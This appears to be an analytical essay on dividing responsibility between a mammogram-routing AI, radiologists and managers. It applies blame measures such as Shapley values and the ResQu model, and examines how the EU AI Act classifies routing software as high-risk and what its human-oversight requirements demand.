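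The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It got the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A routing policy could fail in the same way if it kept scans because they came from a particular machine rather than because they looked healthy. When the policy defers a scan, tracking also requires it to respond to whether this radiologist can judge that scan well. The queue-dependent policy that Saketos and colleagues analyse does respond to a human reason, since long waits harm patients, but a hospital would have to decide whether that reason should determine which women a doctor sees.

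The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If different people have these two kinds of understanding, there is a gap in responsibility. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same happens if the manager moves the threshold to 8,000 because of the software company's false assurance. She accepts the choice as hers but doesn't know its effect, while the company knows the figures but regards the choice as the hospital's, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition for the twelve unseen cancers.

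When a scan is deferred to her, the radiologist knows she will have to answer for her reading, but she may not understand how the policy selects her cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. A radiologist who never asks about her caseload may therefore share responsibility for the errors it causes, but only if someone would have given her an honest answer.

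Both conditions help ensure that someone can answer for a missed cancer. They don't determine how much responsibility each person bears, and a system can meet both while serving a bad purpose.

### Putting a number on responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a party came to making the difference. Let $N$ be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this party did. The party's degree of responsibility is

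$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

or zero if the party was not a cause at all. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

In the 6–5 election, these degrees add up to six, so they are not shares. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI would have found, she and the routing policy each have a degree of 1, because changing either her decision or the routing would have prevented the miss.

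Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which gun holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A radiologist who clears a scan after judging the chance of cancer to be 2% has a degree of blame of 0.02, even if the patient turns out to have cancer.

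A court might consider what a person should have known instead of what she did know. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is zero if he had no idea of the danger, but high if he should have read about it and checked. The manager who believed the company's assurance is in a similar position. For each of the extra 1,000 scans that the AI keeps at the higher threshold, her degree of blame is well under 1%, even if she should have known the figures. Measuring blame one scan at a time can therefore make a policy look almost blameless, even though those decisions together miss six cancers that doctors would have found.

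Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share over many cases instead:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the final decision and $Y$ is what the automation did. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain the decision is, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. The human share is zero if the automation fully determines the decision, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decision has no connection with what the automation did.

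Douer and Meyer applied this calculation to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human makes the final decision to attack. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling the two apart, the human's share of responsibility fell below 20%, because a sensible operator would mostly follow the machine. Making the final decision therefore doesn't guarantee much influence. The calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and it leaves out time pressure.

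In the running example, let $Z$ be whether the service recalls a woman for further tests and $Y$ whether the AI kept her scan. Ignoring false alarms, the human share is 100% when doctors read everything, about 79% when the AI keeps 7,000 scans and about 72% when it keeps 8,000. The AI decides most of the scans, but doctors still account for most of the variation in decisions because nearly all the scans it kept were healthy. Also accounting for the AI's scores could only lower the human share.

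These percentages may help a hospital compare designs, as Douer and Meyer intended, but they can't divide responsibility for one woman's missed cancer. The radiologists' share is an average over kept and deferred scans, although the radiologists had no influence on the kept ones.

### Three missed cancers

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study several methods for assigning each party an amount of blame. The best known is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide joint costs. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply it to performance lost over a sequence of decisions, but a simpler version is enough to divide blame for one missed cancer.

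Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the parties in group $S$ would have prevented the harm by acting correctly while everyone else did what they actually did. Otherwise it is 0. With $n$ parties, party $i$'s share is

$$\beta_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over every group $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. In other words, imagine correcting the parties' decisions one at a time, in every possible order. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its correction is the one that prevents the harm.

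Suppose for now that the AI can recall a woman for tests as well as clear her scan, so that it could have found a cancer by itself.

The routing policy sends a scan to a radiologist, who misses a cancer that the AI would have found. Either leaving the scan with the AI or a correct reading by the radiologist would have prevented the harm. Whichever correction is made first prevents it, so the policy and the radiologist each get half the responsibility.

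(b) The policy defers the scan to the radiologist, who misses a cancer that the AI would also have missed. Having the AI read the scan instead would not have changed the outcome, so if the policy and the radiologist are the only parties counted, the calculation assigns all the responsibility to the radiologist.

(c) The AI keeps the scan and misses the cancer, but the radiologist would have found it. Either deferral to the radiologist or a correct answer from the AI would have prevented the miss, so the policy and the AI each get half the responsibility. The radiologist gets none, because she could not have changed the outcome.

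| Case | Routing policy | AI | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deferred, radiologist wrong, AI would have been right | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (b) Deferred, radiologist wrong, AI would also have been wrong | 0 | not counted | 1 |
| (c) Kept, AI wrong, radiologist would have been right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result for (c) seems right, but the difference between (a) and (b) is harder to defend. In both cases, the radiologist may have looked at the same image for the same time and made the same mistake, yet her share of responsibility doubles if the AI would also have been wrong. She can't know which case she is in unless the screen shows her the AI's answer.

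The harm is the same in both cases, so the difference in the radiologist's share can't be justified by the kind of luck that determines whether a careless driver hits someone and is responsible for a death. It would be better to average over what the AI usually does on such scans. If it would have been right on 60% of them, the radiologist's share would be 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1, or 70%, in both cases. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids the problem because the radiologist's degree of responsibility is 1 in both (a) and (b), but its degrees of responsibility are not shares that add up to a whole.

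The results also depend on what the routing policy could have done instead. In the running example, the AI can only clear scans. If the policy had left any of the ten scans that doctors misread to the AI, the AI would have cleared a cancer. All ten are therefore like case (b), and the doctors get all the responsibility. But if the policy could have sent one of those scans to a less tired colleague who would have found the cancer, the policy gets half the responsibility for that scan.

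### Objections to the shares

Causing harm is different from deserving blame for it. In case (a), the policy may have deferred the scan because all the evidence suggested that the radiologist was the better judge. That would be a good decision with a bad result, but the calculation would still assign the policy half the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern accept that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. People do take such things into account. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites a study by Lagnado and Channon which found that people rate foreseeable actions as both more causal and more blameworthy.

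A routing policy also can't feel guilty or pay compensation, so somebody has to assign its half of the responsibility to the people who built it, bought it or set its threshold. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that a record of who contributed what to work done with AI can't determine who is responsible when an AI-influenced judgment causes harm.

A more modest use of the shares is to decide who owes an explanation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates being answerable from being blameworthy. A person who has to answer may offer a justification, which shows she did nothing wrong, or an excuse, which admits the fault but shows that blame would be unfair. She is open to blame only if both fail. On this view, a half share for the policy in case (a) means its makers must explain why it deferred the scan, and they may have a good explanation. Courts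 apportion damages under their own rules.

The shares are hard to calculate in practice because they depend on events that never happened. An investigator can tell (a) from (b) if the system stored the AI's answer on the deferred scan. If the AI kept the scan, nobody knows what the radiologist would have said, and a doctor who reads it afterwards probably knows there was a cancer to find. Research on deferral often avoids this problem by using data that already includes the experts' answers, an assumption that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists among its limitations. In a working hospital, someone has to estimate the missing answers.

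In simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate of each party's behaviour in the Shapley formula typically gave a party too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They also tested a cautious version that gives each party the lowest share consistent with the evidence. It never gave anyone too much blame, but it left more blame unassigned as the uncertainty increased. The cautious version seems clearly better for judging a named radiologist.

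The shares also depend on which parties are counted. If the AI counts as a party in case (b), the radiologist's share falls from 1 to 2/3, and the policy and the AI get 1/6 each, because the miss would have been prevented if the policy had kept the scan and the AI had read it correctly. Including the AI can also work against the radiologist. Suppose the AI wrongly clears a kept scan, which the radiologist never sees but would also have missed. With all three as parties, the AI gets 2/3, and the policy and the radiologist get 1/6 each.

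Treating the people behind the routing policy separately has a similar effect. In case (a), if a developer and a manager could each have changed the policy so that it kept the scan, three people could each have prevented the miss, and the radiologist's share is 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the developer and the manager would have had to act together, her share is 2/3. A hospital could therefore change a doctor's share by reorganising who has authority over the policy.

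*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also raises the question of how parties should behave once they know how responsibility will be assigned. Suppose one company supplies both the routing policy and the AI. In case (a), where the AI would have been right, the two products together get 1/2 of the responsibility. In case (b), where the AI would have been wrong, they get 1/3, or nothing if the AI isn't counted. So on deferred scans, the formula assigns the company less responsibility if its AI is worse.

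Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that if a method assigns all the blame, gives equal contributors equal shares and gives none to those who contributed nothing, it can't also guarantee that behaving better will never increase an agent's blame. The Shapley value lacks that guarantee. They tested it on two simulated agents steering the same object, where one agent could override the other but incurred a penalty for doing so. That agent's blame was not lowest when it predicted its partner correctly. They proposed a method that satisfies a weaker form of the guarantee, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned.

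The company's incentive to have a worse AI disappears if the company counts as one party, responsible for both the policy and the AI. It then shares responsibility equally with the radiologist for a cancer missed on a deferred scan, whether or not its AI would have found the cancer, and bears full responsibility for every wrongly kept scan. This also removes the difference between (a) and (b). It works only where one company controls both the policy and the AI, so a hospital manager who sets the threshold would still need to count as a separate party.

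"Acting correctly" has to mean acting competently, because if it meant never making a mistake, the company would be responsible for cancers that no existing software could find. The radiologist can be held to what a competent colleague would have found, and the company to what a competently built system would have done. If neither would have found the cancer, no correction could have prevented the miss, so everyone's share is zero. Somebody has to decide what counts as competent before calculating the shares.

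## When does the EU AI Act treat routing software as high-risk?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, already sets out part of what a competent company or hospital must do. It places most of its duties on those who make or use high-risk AI systems. For example, they must make sure that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it. These duties do not apply to a routing policy that is not high-risk.

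The Act has no specific category for routing software, so its status depends on which cases it routes and how. The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the compliance company Secure Privacy, in its guide *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), expects a final version at the end of the year. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which covered recent developments on 24 November, does not mention a final version. Any classification therefore still rests on a draft that the Commission may change.

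### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use its maker intends. The first ground applies to AI that is itself a product under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or is a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the law's requirements. Annex III exhaustively lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, in eight areas that include employment, essential services and law enforcement.

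Software that labels mammograms normal is very likely a medical device, and device law determines whether it needs an outside assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), notes that the Commission reads the assessment condition broadly, so it covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

A company that sells the routing policy separately from the diagnostic model might argue that its product only shortens waiting lists. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, partly supports this argument. A safety component must now have the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people's health and safety or to property, and software that only makes a service more efficient does not count. But software that clears scans by itself doesn't need to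 be a safety component to be high-risk, because it is a product in its own right.

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for both routes. They apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason was the delay in technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

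According to the European Commission, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In the running example, the move from 7,000 kept scans to 8,000 changes a single number and hardly looks like a new design, but it also roughly doubles the false omission rate, so a regulator could reasonably call it significant.

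For both routes, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Intended purpose matters for routing because the same software can send cases to staff in a benefits office or a furniture shop. If a company advertises its router for any kind of case and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses, the Commission would treat the router as intended for those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A hospital or benefits office that gives a high-risk purpose to a router that was not high-risk can become subject to the provider's duties.

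### Does a router only sort?

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose listed use would otherwise make them high-risk. A system qualifies if it performs a "narrow procedural task", improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that are high-risk under the Act's product rules, so a company whose screening software is high-risk as a medical device can't use it, however modest the software's role.

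For listed uses, a provider might argue that a router only sorts cases for people to decide, but this argument can only cover the cases it passes to a person. When the router keeps a case, it does much more than sort. For the cases it passes on, the Act's introductory text partly supports the argument, because one of its examples of a narrow procedural task is a system that classifies incoming documents into categories.

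In the draft's section on listed uses, the European Commission rejects the general defence that people decide the deferred cases. Human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls within a listed use. It can help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to take part.

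Selling the model and the routing policy as two products would not avoid high-risk classification either. When several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption for one part lapses. This applies even to a cutoff that a manager types into a settings page. The cutoff infers nothing from data, so by itself it may not be an AI system under the Act, but the software applies it to a model's scores, and the two together determine who sees the case. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the examination of individual cases.

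The way most routing policies sort cases is the main obstacle to treating them as narrow procedural tasks. The Commission accepts that a system performs such a task when it sorts school applications by the grade applied for, or spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them. It doesn't accept this for systems that score or rank material or label it as more or less useful, because these judgements are likely to affect the later assessment. A confidence threshold, a comparison of expected losses and learning to defer all depend on scores. Software described as "sorting" can still be high-risk, since the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses.

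A provider could still call routing a preparatory task. In the Commission's view, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. Software that shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, while software that evaluates the case or recommends an outcome is not. Deferral falls between these. A message that reads only "please review" recommends nothing, but the system sends it based on an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong about that case. The message can also affect the reviewer's answer, as the survey experiment with clinicians suggested. The exemption requires that the software not influence the substance of the decision, which is hard to argue for deferral.

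A system that falls within a listed use loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Recording someone's age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting what they will do usually is. The Commission applies this to staff as well as to the people whose cases they handle. In one of its examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. That task could qualify for the exemption, but the system also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling, so it remains high-risk.

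These readings are strict because the Commission holds that exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights must be narrow. A court might read the exception more broadly, since the example about classifying documents doesn't specify what the categories may be based on. A provider who relies on a broader reading takes a risk. Providers make the first assessment themselves, but they must document it before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Regulation 2026/1744 shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Authorities can later reclassify the system, and they can fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

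Point 5(a) of Annex III covers public authorities' use of AI to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Under the Commission's draft, a system that only indicates which office or person should assess an application falls outside that point because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. A system that flags applications for a fraud investigation is high-risk, even though a caseworker then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A system that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth is also high-risk.

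The Act seems to treat routing software as high-risk when it decides how soon or how closely anyone will examine a case, but not when it only chooses who will. If a case concerns a listed use, a policy's choice between keeping the case and deferring it to a person is therefore high-risk. Its choice among caseworkers is not, at least as far as applicants are concerned. But who gets the file matters more than this distinction assumes, which is why methods for choosing among several experts exist. If one caseworker would grant a claim and another would wrongly refuse it, the choice between them settles the claim.

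### Routing by a worker's record

Annex III also protects the people who do the work. Point 4(b) covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission explains that complex or lucrative assignments can lead to promotion, while a steady supply of repetitive ones can prevent it.

Punctuality, response times, reliability metrics and performance ratings all count as behaviour or traits in the draft. In one of the Commission's examples, a law firm's software scores associates on their billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to emails and participation in firm activities, then allocates client work by score. The system is high-risk because it affects both the associates' present working conditions and their careers. Software that allocates work by neutral criteria, such as whether a worker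 is available, is close to a delivery address or holds a required licence, falls outside point 4(b).

On one reading of the draft, a routing policy that learns each expert's error rate seems to fall in the same category as the law firm. To choose among several people, developers estimate each person's expected loss, $L_j(x)$, from that person's past decisions. This estimate seems to be a more detailed performance rating. It also predicts how well an identifiable person will perform a task, which is profiling, so the exemption would not be available.

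The Commission discusses task allocation under its own heading, which covers any individual allocation based on behaviour or traits. Its exclusion for day-to-day matters, such as desk space and the timing of lunch breaks, appears in a separate discussion of decisions that affect the terms of employment. This weakens the case a hospital might make that handing out scans is excluded as routine management.

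The hospital's better argument is that it measures radiologists' errors only to protect patients. The Commission excludes systems that monitor workers purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons. It doesn't specify whose safety, and the passage is about monitoring rather than the allocation of work. The hospital would also have to keep the error rates out of appraisals and staffing decisions, which managers might find difficult once they had them. Even then, if the policy stopped sending a radiologist difficult breast scans, she would lose the practice she needs to get better at them.

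Other policies are easier to classify. The policy Saketos and colleagues analyse responds to queue length, which isn't a personal trait. A policy that uses one average error rate for all radiologists doesn't distinguish between them, so it can't allocate work by individual behaviour. The fatigue-aware policy of Zhang and colleagues counts the cases a person has handled. If the hospital applies the same fatigue curve to everyone, this count is closer to a measure of availability than of performance. The policy of Mou and colleagues tracks whether each person's recent answers were correct, so it probably falls within point 4(b).

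A hospital could stay outside point 4(b) by sending breast scans to whichever breast specialist is free. But it then couldn't take into account that a particular doctor, fully qualified on paper, keeps missing one kind of tumour. If the hospital wants to use that information, it has to accept the duties for high-risk systems. These may apply sooner than it expects, because the duties for listed uses begin eight months before those for products.

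### Classifying three routers

A router's classification depends on whether it is an AI system, whether it is part of a regulated product, whether its purpose is a listed use and, if so, whether the exemption applies.

Suppose a benefits office trains a model to sort incoming forms into housing, sickness and unemployment claims and to send each pile to the team that handles it. The model is an AI system, but it isn't part of a regulated product. The nearest listed use is point 5(a), which covers evaluating eligibility. Choosing which team should assess a claim doesn't evaluate eligibility, so the router is not high-risk. If a regulator decided that point 5(a) applied, the provider could still claim the exemption, since sorting claims by type closely resembles sorting school applications by grade. The provider would then have to document its assessment and register the system. Adding a label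 for suspected fraud would make the router high-risk.

A model that ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency is high-risk under point 5(d), which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, in which software identifies life-threatening emergencies among waiting calls and alerts the call-taker. That software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. The exemption doesn't apply, because ranking calls by urgency means evaluating each one. Software that only transcribes panicked or unclear callers falls outside point 5(d), even if it picks out keywords.

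Point 5(d) also covers software that sets the order in which an emergency department sees its patients. If the software also makes a clinical assessment, it may be a medical device. Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that when a high-risk system falls under both a listed use and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, its provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law. Point 5(d) wouldn't apply to the router in the running example, because breast screening is not emergency care.

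The hardest case is a router that matches benefit claims to caseworkers based on the caseworkers' past accuracy. For the claimants, it appears to fall outside point 5(a), because it only chooses who will assess the claim. But it has to analyse the claim to predict which caseworker will handle it best. If it also estimated whether the claimant qualifies, or moved some claims up the queue, it would be high-risk for that reason alone.

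A caseworker's past accuracy is a measure of performance, so the router falls within point 4(b) on the reading above. The exemption doesn't apply, because the router profiles the caseworkers. It would therefore be high-risk from 2 December 2027 because of its effect on them. Its effect on claimants, whose benefits may depend on which caseworker gets the file, would not be enough to make it high-risk.

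## Does a person who sees only some cases provide human oversight?

If a routing system is high-risk, the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee it while it is in use. In the running example, the hospital's radiologists read 3,000 scans but never see the other 7,000, which include the five cancers that the AI misses. That is a reason to doubt the hospital if it says that their reading already meets the requirement.

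### What the Act requires, and from whom

Article 14 of the Act sets out the requirement for human oversight. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system in a safe state.

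The provider has to supply a system that makes all this possible. It can build the oversight measures into the software or leave some to the deployer, but it has to identify the ones it leaves before the system goes on the market. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| | Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the hospital) |
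|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Explains its limits and expected accuracy in the instructions | Chooses competent overseers and trains them |
| Automation bias | Enables overseers to remain aware of it | Has no explicit duty |
| Override and stop | Builds the functions | Gives someone the authority to use them |
| Watching for problems | Describes the oversight measures | Monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |

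Each column depends on the other. A well-trained overseer can override the system only if it has an override function and the hospital lets them use it. The European Commission can relax Article 14 for some regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. That power doesn't extend to Article 26, so the hospital would keep its duties.

### A link in the decision or a check on it

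*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains why taking part in a decision differs from overseeing it. The paper compares a human in the loop to a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. Software that acts only after a person approves works this way. A person "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the process runs without her but she can step in to prevent or change the result. An example is software that acts unless a person objects in time.

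The radiologist must read each deferred scan before the woman gets a result. The AI clears kept scans without the radiologist, who has no way of changing that.

On these definitions, the answer depends on the process described. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes but chooses its own route. Similarly, the screening service has a human in the loop for three in ten of its decisions. A hospital misleads patients if it tells them it keeps "a human in the loop" without mentioning the other seven in ten.

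The radiologist is probably not an overseer even for the deferred scans. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A doctor who reads a deferred scan doesn't correct the AI, because it gave no diagnosis. To oversee the routing policy, she would need to be able to challenge its choices, for example by sending a scan to a colleague or asking to see scans that the AI had kept.

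One person can hold both roles, so the hospital could give its radiologists these powers. But Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. Here, a radiologist with a full queue would have an obvious reason not to ask for more scans. Baum and Laux suggest adding overseers at other levels of the organisation to review overall patterns and check compliance with the law.

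### Who could override a kept case that nobody sees?

Someone can oversee a process from outside by watching it live, reviewing it afterwards or setting limits in advance. According to Baum and Laux, only live oversight can change an individual decision. Oversight counts as live if the overseer can step in before the decision takes effect, even if they don't do so instantly. If the hospital held back its all-clear letters for a week, an overseer would have a week to veto them.

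| | What the overseer does | Can this change one woman's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring with a veto | Checks kept scans before the letters go out | Yes, if she opens that woman's scan |
| Later review | Reads a sample of kept scans after the letters have gone out | No, though the hospital can call the woman back |
| Limits set in advance | Chooses the threshold, or rules out keeping certain kinds of scan | No, but it changes which future scans the AI keeps |

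A veto is useful only if the overseer sees enough to know when to use it. The 7,000 scans the AI keeps include five with cancer. To look for all five, she would have to open every scan, and then the AI would no longer be keeping any. She could instead watch a dashboard and stop the system if, say, the share of scans it keeps jumps after the hospital replaces a scanner, but she couldn't use the dashboard to identify the five scans she needs to veto.

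As a compromise, she could open 700 of the kept scans at random before the letters go out. That sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five cancers, and she might still miss any that it includes.

Alerts do not solve the problem either. The software could flag any kept scan with a warning sign, such as a previous cancer in the woman's file, for a person to check. But a rule that determines which scans a person sees is part of the routing policy, so the flagged scans count as deferred, and no person sees the other kept scans.

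Later review cannot change the letter, but it can sometimes still help. If the hospital finds a cancer in last month's sample, it can call the woman back, and Article 14 mentions reversing an output as well as overriding it. In Baum and Laux's scheme this is a new decision, since the old one has already taken effect. The difference matters more when a tumour has had time to grow than when an office can pay a wrongly refused benefit late. Review does not help women outside the sample, though its results may lead the hospital to change the threshold for future patients.

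Setting limits in advance is the only form of oversight that covers every scan the AI keeps. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for the driver to intervene, although someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The manager who sets the screening threshold is in much the same position. But to count as being on the loop, she must be able to inspect the results and revise her choice, and to be an overseer, she must also have the preparation to judge those results. A manager who sets the threshold once to shorten a waiting list, and never asks how many cancers the AI misses, doesn't meet these requirements.

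### Must a person look at every case?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not one who is present. The wording supports this. Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The legislators were explicit when they wanted people to check every case. With some exceptions, Article 14(5) forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until two people have separately confirmed it.

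Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a similar view in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). It accepts that involving people in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but says that a person must be present at some point in the process and that systems with less oversight need stricter checks and governance.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes a looser model in which people control only how a system behaves overall. In its example, an AI system decides on pay rises, and the overseers check that the results meet a set level of parity but don't examine individual decisions. This makes sense for parity, which can only be judged across a group. It works less well for cancer screening, where the overall figures can look excellent while five women have undetected tumours.

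The proportionate reading seems right about how many cases a person must look at. But nobody can override the system in a particular situation unless someone at the hospital can open a kept scan and send it to a doctor. Adding this function would probably cost little, so a provider would struggle to argue that leaving it out was proportionate. On this reading, a person must be able to open any kept scan but need not look at all of them.

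The European Commission may still answer this question. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission also plans guidelines on complying with the duties for high-risk systems.

### A design with a person in every decision

A hospital could avoid the problem by never letting the AI decide a case alone. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this with fewer people than a panel of doctors would need. One person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

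Suppose each person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H.$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. The average number of people per case is one plus the probability of a disagreement:

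$$2 - \bigl[p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)\bigr].$$

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time and needs 1.29 people per case. A majority vote among three people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, is right 89.6% of the time and needs 2.32 people per case.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets of human and AI judgements, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was more accurate than the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. Human and machine errors also overlapped, so a second opinion could correct fewer of them than the formula assumes. In these datasets, keeping a person in every decision reduced accuracy and added labour.

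In the running example, the tree could treat the AI's 7,000 low scores as "no cancer" and the other 3,000 as "cancer". One doctor would read all 10,000 scans, and a second would settle about 2,900 disagreements, nearly all of them over healthy scans that the AI had flagged. Suppose each reading finds 82% of cancers, all errors are independent, and false alarms by doctors don't matter. Of the 95 cancers that the AI flagged, the service would miss only those that both doctors overlook, about three. Of the five that the AI scored low, it would miss any that either doctor overlooks, about two. The service would therefore miss about five cancers instead of 15, but it would need about 12,900 readings instead of 3,000. The real number of misses would probably be higher, because a faint tumour is hard for both the AI and the doctors to detect.

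The workload looks more reasonable in services where two radiologists already read every mammogram, as EU guidelines recommend. These services need at least 20,000 readings for 10,000 scans.

Whoever sets the AI's threshold still has influence under this design. Two doctors must agree to clear a scan if the AI labels every scan as cancer, or to recall a woman if it labels every scan as normal.

Berger and colleagues say the tree guarantees human agency and accountability, because at least one person approves every decision. But those people are what Baum and Laux call gates. None of them watches the overall pattern of errors or can stop the system, so the hospital would still have to appoint an overseer.

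### Who has to prevent automation bias?

In the confirmation tree, the first doctor judges the scan before the AI's answer can sway her. The AI Act doesn't require this design. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

They argue that this duty doesn't match the reasons people rely too much on machines. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but heavy workloads, tiredness, poor training and the working environment also contribute, and the deployer has more control over most of these. For example, a software company could print a warning in the manual while the hospital gave its overseer too many scans to question any of them.

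Laux and Ruschemeier propose two ways to close the gap. First, they read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to mean that the "training" and "support" a deployer must provide include help against automation bias. Second, they argue that a warning isn't enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Both readings are plausible, but the courts haven't been able to confirm them because the duties don't apply yet.

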